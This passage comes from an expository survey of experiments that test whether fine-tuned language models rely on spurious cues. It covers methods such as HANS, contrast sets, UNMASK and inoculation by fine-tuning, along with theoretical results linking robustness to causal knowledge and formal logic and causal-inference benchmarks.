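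- No other cue changes between the sets.
- Odd wording costs the same whether or not the cue is intact. If it makes the model fall back on the name, the control will understate the cost, because the name usually gives the right answer in the control reviews.

Adding or removing the name in a review avoids some of these assumptions. If the model follows one rule per review, the share of its labels that change equals s, and the experimenter doesn't need to know how accurate either rule is.

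*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated a similar test. One language model proposed surface patterns, and statistical tests kept those that correlated with a label. Another language model then rewrote examples to remove a pattern while preserving the correct answer. If the classifier relied on the pattern, the probability it assigned to the associated label should fall. Of ten patterns found in MNLI, the procedure confirmed that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern paired "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It had an odds ratio of about 10 with its label, but the procedure did not confirm that either model relied on it.

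On two sets of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 patterns that correlated with the labels, and found that BERT relied on none of them. They attribute this to the patterns being mostly words that express the sentiment itself. Although they ran the sentiment test on one model with one seed, it illustrates why a correlation in the data is a reason to test for a shortcut but doesn't show that the model uses one.

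### Ruling out other reasons for a lower score

An edit may accidentally change the correct answer. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct answer. If the other six still had their old labels, a perfect model would score six points lower, which in the film example would look like a reliance of 0.075 on the name. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that an edit can't keep every other property of a text fixed. Their procedure often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributed.

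Unfamiliar wording is harder to rule out as the cause of a failure. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed training the model briefly on a few of the altered examples, then testing it on other altered examples and on the original test. If accuracy recovers on the altered examples and stays high on the original test, they attribute the earlier failure to a gap in the training data. If neither score changes, they attribute it to a weakness of the model. If accuracy falls on the original test, that suggests the two datasets conflict in some way.

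They tried this with two neural networks that predate the widespread use of pretrained models like BERT. One altered test added "and true is true" to each hypothesis, and another added "and false is not true". One of the networks recovered more than 90% of its lost accuracy on each test after further training on 100 examples, which is less than 0.03% of MNLI's training data. But further training barely helped either network with misspellings.

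Recovery shows that the model could do the task on such sentences after very little extra training. It doesn't show that the model stopped using the original cue, because the model might only have learned to ignore the added phrase. It also doesn't rule out that the model relied on the cue before the extra training.

The altered examples can also contain a shortcut of their own. On a test of numerical reasoning, one network recovered fully after training on 100 examples, but its accuracy on MNLI fell. Liu and colleagues doubted that it had learned arithmetic so quickly, and found that three simple rules scored over 80% on the test. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the label "neutral".

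A model may fail the test simply because the items are too hard for it. A high score on items where the cue gives the right answer doesn't rule this out, since the shortcut works there too. Training the same model on similar items in which the cue predicts nothing is more informative. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS examples, accuracy reached 100%, so those sentences were not beyond the models' capacity. That result doesn't show what the models had already learned from MNLI, though.

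Accuracy near chance hides differences. If a model scores 52% on a two-way test with the original variable names and 50% with placeholders, the lexical gap is only two points, but the original score was only two points above chance. Guessing can also produce the same accuracy as partial reliance on a cue. In the film example, a model that guessed on about three quarters of the reversed reviews and read the opinion in the rest would score 61%, like the model with s = 0.4. The two models would differ on the few reversed reviews in which the name still points to the correct label, where the guessing model would score about 61% and the model with s = 0.4 would score 97%.

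Small test sets add sampling noise. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 ordinary and 100 reversed reviews, scores of 93% and 61% give a 95% interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.53 for s, even if every assumption of the mixture holds. With 2,000 reviews in each set, the interval narrows to about 0.37 to 0.43. Subtracting the drop in accuracy caused by unfamiliar wording adds more noise, because that drop is also an estimate.

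Adding test items doesn't reduce real differences in quality between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separated these differences from chance variation due to the choice of test items by fine-tuning BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on the same task, MRPC. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. On an unlimited test set, it would be an estimated 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large. Most of the variation between BERT-base runs was therefore due to the particular test items, while the BERT-large runs differed in quality.

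Out-of-distribution tests can reveal much larger differences between runs than in-distribution tests do. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which 50 networks learned to replace symbols. All of them usually scored above 99% in distribution, but in the most variable out-of-distribution case their scores ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. An average over such runs can describe a strategy that few of them used. For the 100 BERT models, the average would combine runs that used grammar with some success and runs that, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, behaved as though word order didn't matter. Reports should therefore include each run's score along with the average.

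### Why robustness bears on causal knowledge

A model that follows the director's name will do badly where the name misleads. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a less obvious result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. For a broad class of decision tasks, a model cannot do well across a sufficiently wide range of conditions without causal knowledge, whatever strategy it uses.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. Regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's policy. A local intervention sets a variable to a value or transforms its value without reference to the other variables. A mixture applies one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

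Richens and Everitt proved that if we know an agent's policy under every mixture of local interventions, and the policy is optimal each time, we can work out the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect utility. If the agent's regret is at most δ in every case, we can recover an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, though some weak causal links may be impossible to detect. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

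The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the variables that determine utility, which is true when a classifier labels a review but not when a robot moves an object. It also assumes that the best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, that the agent knows which intervention has taken place, and that the observer knows the utility function. The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions have finely tuned probabilities that would have zero chance of arising if they were drawn from a smooth distribution.

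The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must guess whether a review is positive, knowing only how somebody intervened on it, and earns one point for a correct guess. We want to find p, the probability that the review is positive when somebody inserts the director's name.

1. Insert the name and leave the verdict alone. If p is 0.7, the best guess is "positive".
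2. Insert the name and also force the verdict to be negative. The best guess is now "negative".
3. Use the intervention from step 1 with probability q and the one from step 2 otherwise. The review is positive with probability qp, so the best guess changes where qp = 0.5.
4. Vary q until the agent's guess changes. If this happens at q = 0.714, then p = 0.5/0.714 = 0.7.

We can repeat the procedure with the name removed. If the agent's guess changes at a different point, inserting the name affects the probability of a positive verdict; otherwise, it has no effect. The guesses therefore reveal whether this causal link exists, even though we never asked the agent about it. For longer causal chains, the proof starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works backwards to their causes.

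An agent with some regret may change its guess slightly too early or too late. If its regret never exceeds 0.02, we can infer from a change at q = 0.714 only that p is between about 0.69 and 0.71.

Richens and Everitt say such an agent has learned a causal model because its policies contain the same information as one. Their theorem doesn't show where that information is in the network or whether the agent could explain it in words.

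It may not even apply to a classifier that sees the whole review, because it assumes that the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities. If the text determines the correct label, the same rule is best for any distribution of reviews. The opinion model from the first section stays accurate however the link between names and verdicts changes, but it contains no information about why reviewers mention directors. It has learned the causal mechanism of its task without learning a causal model of how the reviews came about.

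Even when a task meets the premises, a finite test set falls far short of what the theorem requires. If an experimenter tries only q = 0.6 and q = 0.8, and the agent guesses "negative" and then "positive", p could be anywhere between 0.625 and 0.833. The theorem requires the whole range of mixtures on every relevant variable, including variables the agent can't observe. It also limits the regret under each intervention separately, whereas an agent can have a high average score and still fail completely under one of them.

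Experimenters also don't usually tell a classifier how the test data differ from the training data. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that must infer their circumstances from experience, so any knowledge of the environment must be in their memory. Richens and Everitt respond to the worry about agents that are told about a change by noting that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires at least the same knowledge.

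*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example in which an observer can't tell which causal model guides an AI system, even after seeing it choose well under ordinary conditions. The system chooses between two treatments, and the patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two causal models agree exactly on what happens after each treatment under ordinary conditions, but they differ when a second drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at one value. Under one model, treatment 1 then has a good outcome for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. The observer therefore can't predict which treatment the system will prefer once the second drug is in use.

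Bellot and colleagues do, however, derive a condition under which observations let us rule out at least one decision in the new environment. This condition is easier to meet when the intervention sets a variable to a value that was already common in the old environment. A limited test can therefore establish part of what a model will do, provided the new conditions don't differ too much from those already seen.

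A later theorem does not require success in every case. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers agents that bet on how often an action will lead from one state to another over n attempts. If an agent's average regret across these bets is low, an observer can recover approximate transition probabilities from its choices. The error bound has one term that shrinks as 1/√n and another proportional to the average regret. Average regret is closer to an ordinary test score, but Nayebi stresses that an agent only has to make the distinctions that the tests probe to succeed. A model can therefore pass many tests of a director's name without having learned anything about sarcasm.

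### Whether one test predicts another

Passing one out-of-distribution test might still be evidence that a model will pass others, if the same ability helped with all of them. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in natural language inference in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* They fine-tuned eight models from three families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on small samples of MNLI or SNLI. The main experiments used 128 examples per sample and three training runs per model. At intervals during training, the researchers tested each model on the dataset it was learning from and on seven others.

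A model that improves in distribution tends to improve elsewhere too, so raw correlations between test scores would be high for an uninteresting reason. To remove this effect, the researchers fitted a curve f that predicts each out-of-distribution score from the in-distribution score at the same point in training. The residual is

residual = out-of-distribution score − f(in-distribution score)

and is positive when the model does better on the out-of-distribution test than its in-distribution score would suggest. The partial correlation between two tests is the correlation between their residuals. A value near 1 means that unexpectedly good performance on one test goes with unexpectedly good performance on the other.

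HANS and PAWS might seem likely to agree, since PAWS also contains misleading word overlap, in paraphrase problems made by scrambling words. Yet their partial correlation varied widely:

| Model | Fine-tuned on MNLI | Fine-tuned on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.37 | −0.16 |
| OPT 13B | 0.39 | −0.10 |
| OPT 30B | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| SmolLM 3B | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| OLMo2 7B | −0.28 | 0.29 |
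| OLMo2 13B | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| OLMo2 32B | −0.49 | −0.32 |

Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern across pairs of tests, model sizes or training sets. SmolLM, a newer model, had higher average partial correlations than OPT 2.7B, so results may transfer better in some models than in others.

Accuracy also varied between test sets. After fine-tuning on SNLI, OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where chance was 50%. An experimenter who ran only one of these tests could have concluded either that the model was robust or that it hadn't learned the task, depending on which test they chose.

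The correlations need some caution because many of the scores on HANS and PAWS were close to chance, where small random changes can dominate the residuals. Repeated measurements during a training run also aren't independent, and there were only three runs per model. Boglioni and colleagues note that a better fit for f tended to go with higher partial correlations, so better curves might have shown more agreement between the tests. They studied only language inference, and their checks for test examples in the pretraining data were mostly inconclusive. Because they compared points within training runs, they didn't measure whether a model that does better than others on one test will also do better on another.

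In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examined how 22 training methods meant to reduce reliance on cues ranked on eight tests that break a correlation, most of them for image classification. The best method on Waterbirds, where a bird's background is the cue, was the second worst on another image test.

They proposed three conditions for a useful test. Ordinary training should fail on some groups of examples, different methods should get different scores, and the test should agree most with other tests in which the cue causes similar difficulty. To measure this difficulty, they compared an ordinary model with one trained to give rare groups more weight, and calculated how much better the second predicted the labels of the worst-performing group. The MNLI test met the first two conditions but not the third, so a method's rank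 on it was a poor guide to its rank on tests of similar difficulty.

If a fine-tuned model fails one well-controlled test, that is enough to show that it relies on a particular cue, even if it passes other tests. Success on one test supports a narrower conclusion. For example, a high score on HANS is good evidence that a model doesn't simply follow word overlap in those kinds of sentences, but not that it has learned when one sentence implies another. The broader claim would need support from tests that break different cues, with controls and several training runs for each.

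## Tests on text classification and language inference

BERT came within three points of the average untrained person's score on a test of argument comprehension. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Niven and Kao looked for another explanation of this result, because the test seemed to require world knowledge that nobody had given the model.

Each item has a claim, a reason and two warrants, which are assumptions that connect the reason to a conclusion. The model has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. The other warrant makes the reason support the opposite.

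| | Original item (paraphrased) | Altered item (paraphrased) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google isn't a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
| Correct warrant | Rival search engines do not send their users to Google | Every rival search engine sends its users to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Every rival search engine sends its users to Google | Rival search engines do not send their users to Google |

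In 64% of the items, one warrant contained "not" and the other didn't, and the one with "not" was correct 61% of the time. To test how well a model could score using such cues, Niven and Kao fine-tuned BERT on the warrants alone. The best run scored 71%, even though the model had no claim or reason and therefore no argument to complete. The best run on full items scored 77%.

The word "not" can't explain much of this by itself. In the test set, the warrant with "not" was correct only 52% of the time, so a model that picked that warrant when it could and otherwise guessed would score about 52%. BERT must have combined many weaker cues. Niven and Kao found that it relied on "not" less than simpler networks did, because it had learned when to ignore the word.

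The experiment with warrants alone shows that cues were enough for a high score, but a model that sees the whole item might still use the argument. The altered items test whether it does. Negating the claim swaps the correct and wrong warrants, so a model that ignores the claim scores exactly 50% on a test that includes both versions. BERT's best run fell to 53%, and its median was about 50%. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. But 1,210 training examples gave it little opportunity to learn this, and 5 of the 20 original runs failed to train at all.

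### Word overlap and the HANS test

BERT scores 84% on the ordinary test for MNLI, a large language inference dataset. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS to test whether models fine-tuned on MNLI follow any of three rules. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 examples from each. Each rule gives the right answer on half of its examples.

| Rule: predict entailment if... | Example where the rule fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where it is wrong |
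|---|---|---|---|
| all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 95% | 16% |
| the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" | 99% | 4% |
| the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" | 98% | 16% |

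The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", because in the premise the judge pays the actor. The overlap rule still gives "entailment", since every word in the hypothesis appears in the premise. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor", however, does entail the hypothesis. The two premises contain exactly the same words, so only a model that uses word order can label both correctly.

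Training on MNLI rarely penalises a model for ignoring word order. Among the 392,702 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 in which the overlap rule gives the right label and 261 in which it gives the wrong one. Tu and colleagues later counted 727 exceptions, which is still a tiny share. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label those correctly with a second shortcut, predicting a contradiction whenever only the premise contains a negation, which would leave 128 exceptions, or about 0.03% of the training set.

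HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, although three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was "entailment" (75%) or "non-entailment" (77%), while nearly all of BERT's errors were wrong answers of "entailment", as the rules predict.

Joshi and colleagues object that HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences that begin with "Probably". On high-overlap pairs without entailment, their models scored 56.2% when the pairs came from HANS and 93.6% when they came from MNLI's own test data, so unfamiliar grammar may account for part of the failure on HANS. But the 93.6% is hard to interpret, because the negation shortcut would get many of the MNLI pairs right if negations are as common in such pairs in the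 test data as in the training data. Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain why BERT got passives right when they entail the hypothesis and wrong when they don't. That pattern held across the 100 models of McCoy and colleagues, even though scores on some other constructions varied widely.

### Texts edited by people

Templates produce artificial sentences, whereas *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) used real texts edited by people. Crowd workers reversed the verdicts of IMDb film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Anything the workers left alone, such as the film's genre, now appeared with the opposite label. The edited reviews therefore reverse the link between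 many cues and the label at once, including cues that nobody has identified.

| Model | Training reviews | Original test reviews | Edited test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| LSTM | 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| BERT | 1,700 original | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | 1,700 edited | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| BERT | 3,400 original | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| BERT | 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 88.5% | 95.1% |

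The linear classifier had given large weights to words such as "romantic" and "horror", and it did no better than guessing on the edited reviews. BERT's accuracy fell by only about five points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining text may have included many cases where such patterns didn't hold.

Training BERT on a mix of original and edited reviews, rather than on the same number of originals, raised its accuracy on edited reviews by nine points and lowered it on originals by less than two. Some of that gain may come from the editors' habits, since another BERT model learned to tell edited reviews from originals with 77% accuracy. Tests on text from other sources avoid this problem, and BERT still scored higher on them when trained on the mixed set than on the same number of originals. It scored 85.1% against 80.0% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% against 79.3% on Twitter posts,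 and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp reviews.

BERT did much worse when Kaushik and colleagues applied the same method to SNLI. Editors changed the premise so that the label changed, but left the hypothesis as it was. After fine-tuning on 1,670 original pairs, BERT scored 72.2% on original test pairs and 39.7% on pairs with edited premises, where always choosing the most common label would score about 35%. With all 500,000 original training pairs, about 300 times as many, the scores rose to 90.4% and 54.3%, but the gap between them did not narrow.

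Cues in the hypotheses explain at least part of this gap. An LSTM that saw only the hypotheses scored 69.0% on original pairs, because annotators had left cues to the label in the hypotheses they wrote. On pairs with edited premises it scored 15.4%, far below chance, because the cues still matched the old label. BERT's large drop suggests that it also relied partly on the hypothesis alone. Sentiment classifiers have less opportunity to rely on such cues, because many words that predict the label also express the opinion. This fits Ravuru and Srivastava's finding that BERT relied on none of the suspicious patterns they could test in film reviews.

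*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extended the use of minimal edits to ten datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well made the edits without checking which ones would fool a model. The paper introduced a measure called consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right.

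| Task | Model | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether a statement supports a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Questions that require tracking who is who (Quoref) | XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| Questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic (DROP) | MTMSN, built on BERT | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

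The scores for original and edited items are accuracies, except on Quoref and DROP, where they are F1 scores that give credit for partly correct answers. The IMDb figures imply that BERT almost never misclassified both versions of a review. If every edit reversed the correct label, BERT must have given both versions the same label in about 22% of pairs.

To check whether the edited items were harder, the researchers answered at least 100 pairs themselves on each of four datasets. Their accuracy on IMDb barely changed, falling from 94.3% to 93.9%. On Quoref their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so greater difficulty may account for nearly half of the model's 15-point drop there.

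A lower score on a contrast set shows that a model handles some changes wrongly, but usually not which cue caused the errors. The contrast set for DROP is a partial exception. DROP's questions about the order of events tend to follow the order of the paragraph, so the editors rearranged the events. The model's F1 score was 47.3 on those items and 67.5 on items to which the editors had added reasoning steps. More reasoning should make a question harder, so the lower score on the reordered items suggests that the model relied on the paragraph's order.

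Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model has learned the right rule, because nobody can write every relevant edit.

### What larger models do on the same tests

These experiments all used models that are now small and old. UNMASK, an automated procedure by Ravuru and Srivastava, shows which cues a better-pretrained model stops using. Its language model processed 5,000 MNLI examples without their labels and wrote each pattern it found as a line of code, so that a program could check every example for it. The ten patterns tested on the models included word overlap and negation, which earlier researchers had found by hand, and a link between hypothesis length and the label "neutral".

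Three patterns associated with "contradiction" influenced BERT but had no clear effect on RoBERTa in any of three runs. RoBERTa also scored 74% on HANS, compared with 52% for BERT. Better pretraining therefore weakened some shortcuts but did not remove them all.

RoBERTa was more robust than BERT to word overlap, but this advantage did not extend to mentions of identity in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not. Six of the ten patterns that UNMASK found in the dataset involved words for demographic groups, and removing the patterns changed both models' predictions. BERT classified 92.6% of comments correctly overall. But when Ravuru and Srivastava divided the comments into 16 groups by label and by the identity mentioned, its accuracy in the worst group was 59.0%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was lower, at 55.7%.

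Larger models score much higher on HANS. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) found that the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT consistently outperformed the base versions when fine-tuned for long enough. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that a DeBERTa-v3-Base model fine-tuned on MNLI scored 98.5% on the word-overlap part of HANS, and that a T5 model with 11 billion parameters fine-tuned on SNLI scored 98.95%. Both did better there than on their in-distribution tests. Half of the examples in that part of HANS contradict the overlap rule, so a model that scores 98.5% must get at least 97% of those examples right.

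These results cover only the models that gained most relative to their ordinary score, but they show that fine-tuning on ordinary inference data can produce a model that doesn't follow the overlap rule. In fact-checking, a model with 13 billion parameters fell only from 97.0% to 93.0% on a test designed to break the link between a claim's wording and its label. By contrast, *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that BERT-base scores only about 59% on HANS after standard fine-tuning.

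### Better use of grammar or exposure to the test?

HANS has been public since 2019, so newer models' pretraining data may include its sentences. Researchers still use it as an out-of-distribution test, for example in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026). *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) kept HANS out of the fine-tuning data for Llama-2-7B, but that doesn't rule out exposure during pretraining.

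McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 new sentence pairs in the style of HANS to the MNLI training data, and BERT then scored about 100% on every part of the HANS test. To check whether BERT had merely memorised the templates, they repeated the training with some templates left out.

Some of what BERT learned did transfer. It correctly classified every sentence with subject and object swapped, even though the added data contained no such examples. But when every passive in the added data entailed the hypothesis, BERT got every passive without entailment wrong, and vice versa. It had apparently learned another shortcut, giving all passives the same label. A perfect score on HANS after exposure to its templates is therefore weak evidence that a model uses grammar correctly.

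Exposure to HANS can't explain all of the improvement, however. BERT predates HANS, yet Tu and colleagues found that BERT-large did better on it than BERT-base. At least part of the benefit of scale must therefore come from better use of the sentences. It is uncertain how much of later models' near-perfect scores comes from the same source, and tests with new constructions would be more informative than another run on HANS.

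High scores on ordinary tests such as MNLI can also overstate how well recent commercial models draw inferences. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed all the nouns from MNLI problems, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 kept between 36% and 56% of their above-chance accuracy. Without nouns, "The actor was paid by the judge" becomes "The was paid by the", which leaves little to reason about. The models may have used cues in the remaining words or remembered the published items, and some problems may still have been solvable. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

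### New cues in newer models

Experimenters can largely avoid the problem of exposure by planting a new cue in the fine-tuning data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) did this with sentence structure. It fine-tuned OLMo-2 models, already pretrained on trillions of tokens, to complete facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries, for instance, took the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". In the correlation-breaking test, the model had to complete a fact about a country in the sentence structure used for facts about genres.

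| Model size | Usual structure | Paraphrase with a new structure | Structure from another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 75% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 84% | 40% |

The paraphrases are a rough control for unfamiliar wording. The smallest model lost 40 points on them, so most of its 51-point drop on the test could be due to a general difficulty with rewording. The largest model lost only 10 points on paraphrases but 54 when the structure belonged to another subject. It handled new structures well, and misleading ones caused most of its errors. When key words in the usual sentence were replaced with their antonyms, it still gave the expected answer 93% of the time.

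Whether this structure is a spurious cue is debatable. Shaib and colleagues kept the wording vague so that it wouldn't reveal the subject. But a person has a birthplace, an occupation and a religion, and a sentence that mentions only "an association" doesn't indicate which one to supply. In the training data, the structure may have been the best available indication of which one to supply. If so, a model that used it would be following the instructions as it had learned them.

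Shaib and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning them, by varying the phrasing of instructions for existing tasks. They counted a phrasing as familiar for an item if the model had answered that item correctly with it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. On sentiment classification, with key words replaced by synonyms, OLMo-2-7B fell from 85% on familiar phrasings to 48% on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both. These drops are weaker evidence of a shortcut, because a model that gets a question wrong is likely to get a near-copy wrong too, whatever the reason for the first mistake. Shaib and colleagues could also confirm only for OLMo-2 that the training data included the relevant data.

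A simpler cue is the position of the correct answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions where option C was correct about 75% of the time. They used COCONUT, a method that gradually replaces written reasoning steps with internal vectors called latent tokens, which can't be read as text. In the test, the correct answers were spread evenly across the options.

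Overall accuracy was only slightly lower than after training on balanced data, so it would have hidden most of the change in the model's mistakes. About 70% of its wrong answers were option C, compared with roughly 30% after balanced training. The model seems to have used a question's content when it could and chosen C when it couldn't.

A cue that always pointed to the right answer in training had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues added passages to a set of open-ended questions, each related to the correct answer but not stating it. A model fine-tuned on these questions scored nearly 100% when the test passages pointed to the right answer, 13% without passages, and almost zero when the passages pointed to a wrong answer. A model fine-tuned without the passages scored slightly above 60% in all three conditions.

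Zhang and colleagues attribute this reliance to the latent tokens, partly because it rose sharply after the first pass through the data, when training began to introduce them. But the model had also trained longer on the shortcut by then, and they did not fine-tune a comparison model that kept its written reasoning throughout. Their results show that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn both shortcuts during fine-tuning, but not that latent reasoning makes this more likely.

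## Fine-tuning on formal problems of logic and causal inference

Researchers disagree about which words in a review or a sentence pair a model should use. Formal problems avoid much of this dispute because a known procedure derives every correct answer from the problem's text. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether BERT could learn such a procedure from example problems in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022).

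Each problem in the SimpleLogic collection consists of facts, rules and a query. For example, suppose that Alice is kind, that kind people are calm, and that people who are both calm and brave are happy. Is Alice happy? We can prove that she is calm but not that she is brave, so the answer is no. The rules are random, so the meanings of the adjectives don't help. A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and it needs at most six steps of reasoning.

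Forward chaining solves all of these problems. It starts with the known facts, adds everything that follows from them under the rules, and repeats until nothing new appears. Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT model with n layers can carry out up to n − 2 steps of forward chaining. They also wrote out suitable parameters for the 12-layer BERT-base. The resulting model solved every problem of up to ten steps, so the size of the network would not explain a trained BERT's failure on SimpleLogic.

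They then trained ordinary BERT models on problems generated in two ways, with 560,000 problems in each dataset. In the "rules first" method, they drew facts and rules at random and then worked out the answer. In the "labels first" method, they randomly chose which adjectives were true of Alice and then drew facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic. The table gives accuracy by the number of reasoning steps.

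| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

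Forward chaining works equally well regardless of how the problems are generated, so none of these models had learned it fully. The model trained on rules-first problems may have learned a shallow version, since its accuracy stayed above 99% on labels-first problems of up to two steps. The model trained on labels-first problems did not learn even that, since its accuracy on rules-first problems had already fallen to 66.9% at one step.

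### Statistical features of logic problems

Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to statistical features, which are properties of a whole problem that correlate with its answer. The simplest is the number of rules. Adding a rule cannot make a provable statement unprovable, so the answer is yes more often in problems with more rules. In the rules-first data, the answer was yes for about half of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. The number of facts has a similar effect. Longer rules have the opposite effect, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one.

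To test whether BERT used the number of rules to predict the answer, the researchers built a balanced version of the rules-first data, in which yes and no answers were about equally common for every number of rules up to 80. On six-step problems, the original model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced data, which suggests that it had relied on the number of rules to some extent. A model trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on six-step labels-first problems, compared with 57.3% for the original. The number of rules therefore explains part of the failure on labels-first problems, but most of the failure remained after balancing.

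Balancing several features at once quickly becomes expensive. If a share p of the problems with some property have the answer yes, and p is above one half, balancing them means discarding all but 2(1 − p) of those problems. To end up with as many as before, the experimenter has to generate

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, p is 0.908 and k is about 5.5. Restricting these to problems whose rules and facts have an average length of about 2.7 raises p to 0.975 and k to 20. Restricting them further to problems with exactly 58 rules raises p to 0.991 and k to about 56. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can remove all the statistical features, both because of this cost and because nobody can list them all.

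The training data may not need to be perfectly balanced, though. Lovering and colleagues found that a few counterexamples can be enough when a model can easily extract the causal factor. The rules-first data contained plenty of counterexamples, including the 7% of 80-rule problems with the answer no, but BERT still relied on the number of rules. This result fits their finding, because six steps of deduction are probably much harder to extract than a count.

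### How Corr2Cause works

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a formal test of causal reasoning. Each item lists the correlations and independencies among two to six variables, followed by a causal claim about two of them, and the model must judge whether the claim follows. The variables are letters, so a model can't answer by recalling facts about the world, as Zečević and colleagues say "causal parrots" do. Every item also describes a closed system, in which no hidden variable affects the ones listed.

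The correct answers depend on d-separation, a rule for reading independencies off a causal graph. A path between two variables is a sequence of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables Z blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The path contains a chain (→ M →) or a fork (← M →), and M is in Z.
- The path contains a collider (→ M ←), and neither M nor anything that M affects, directly or indirectly, is in Z.

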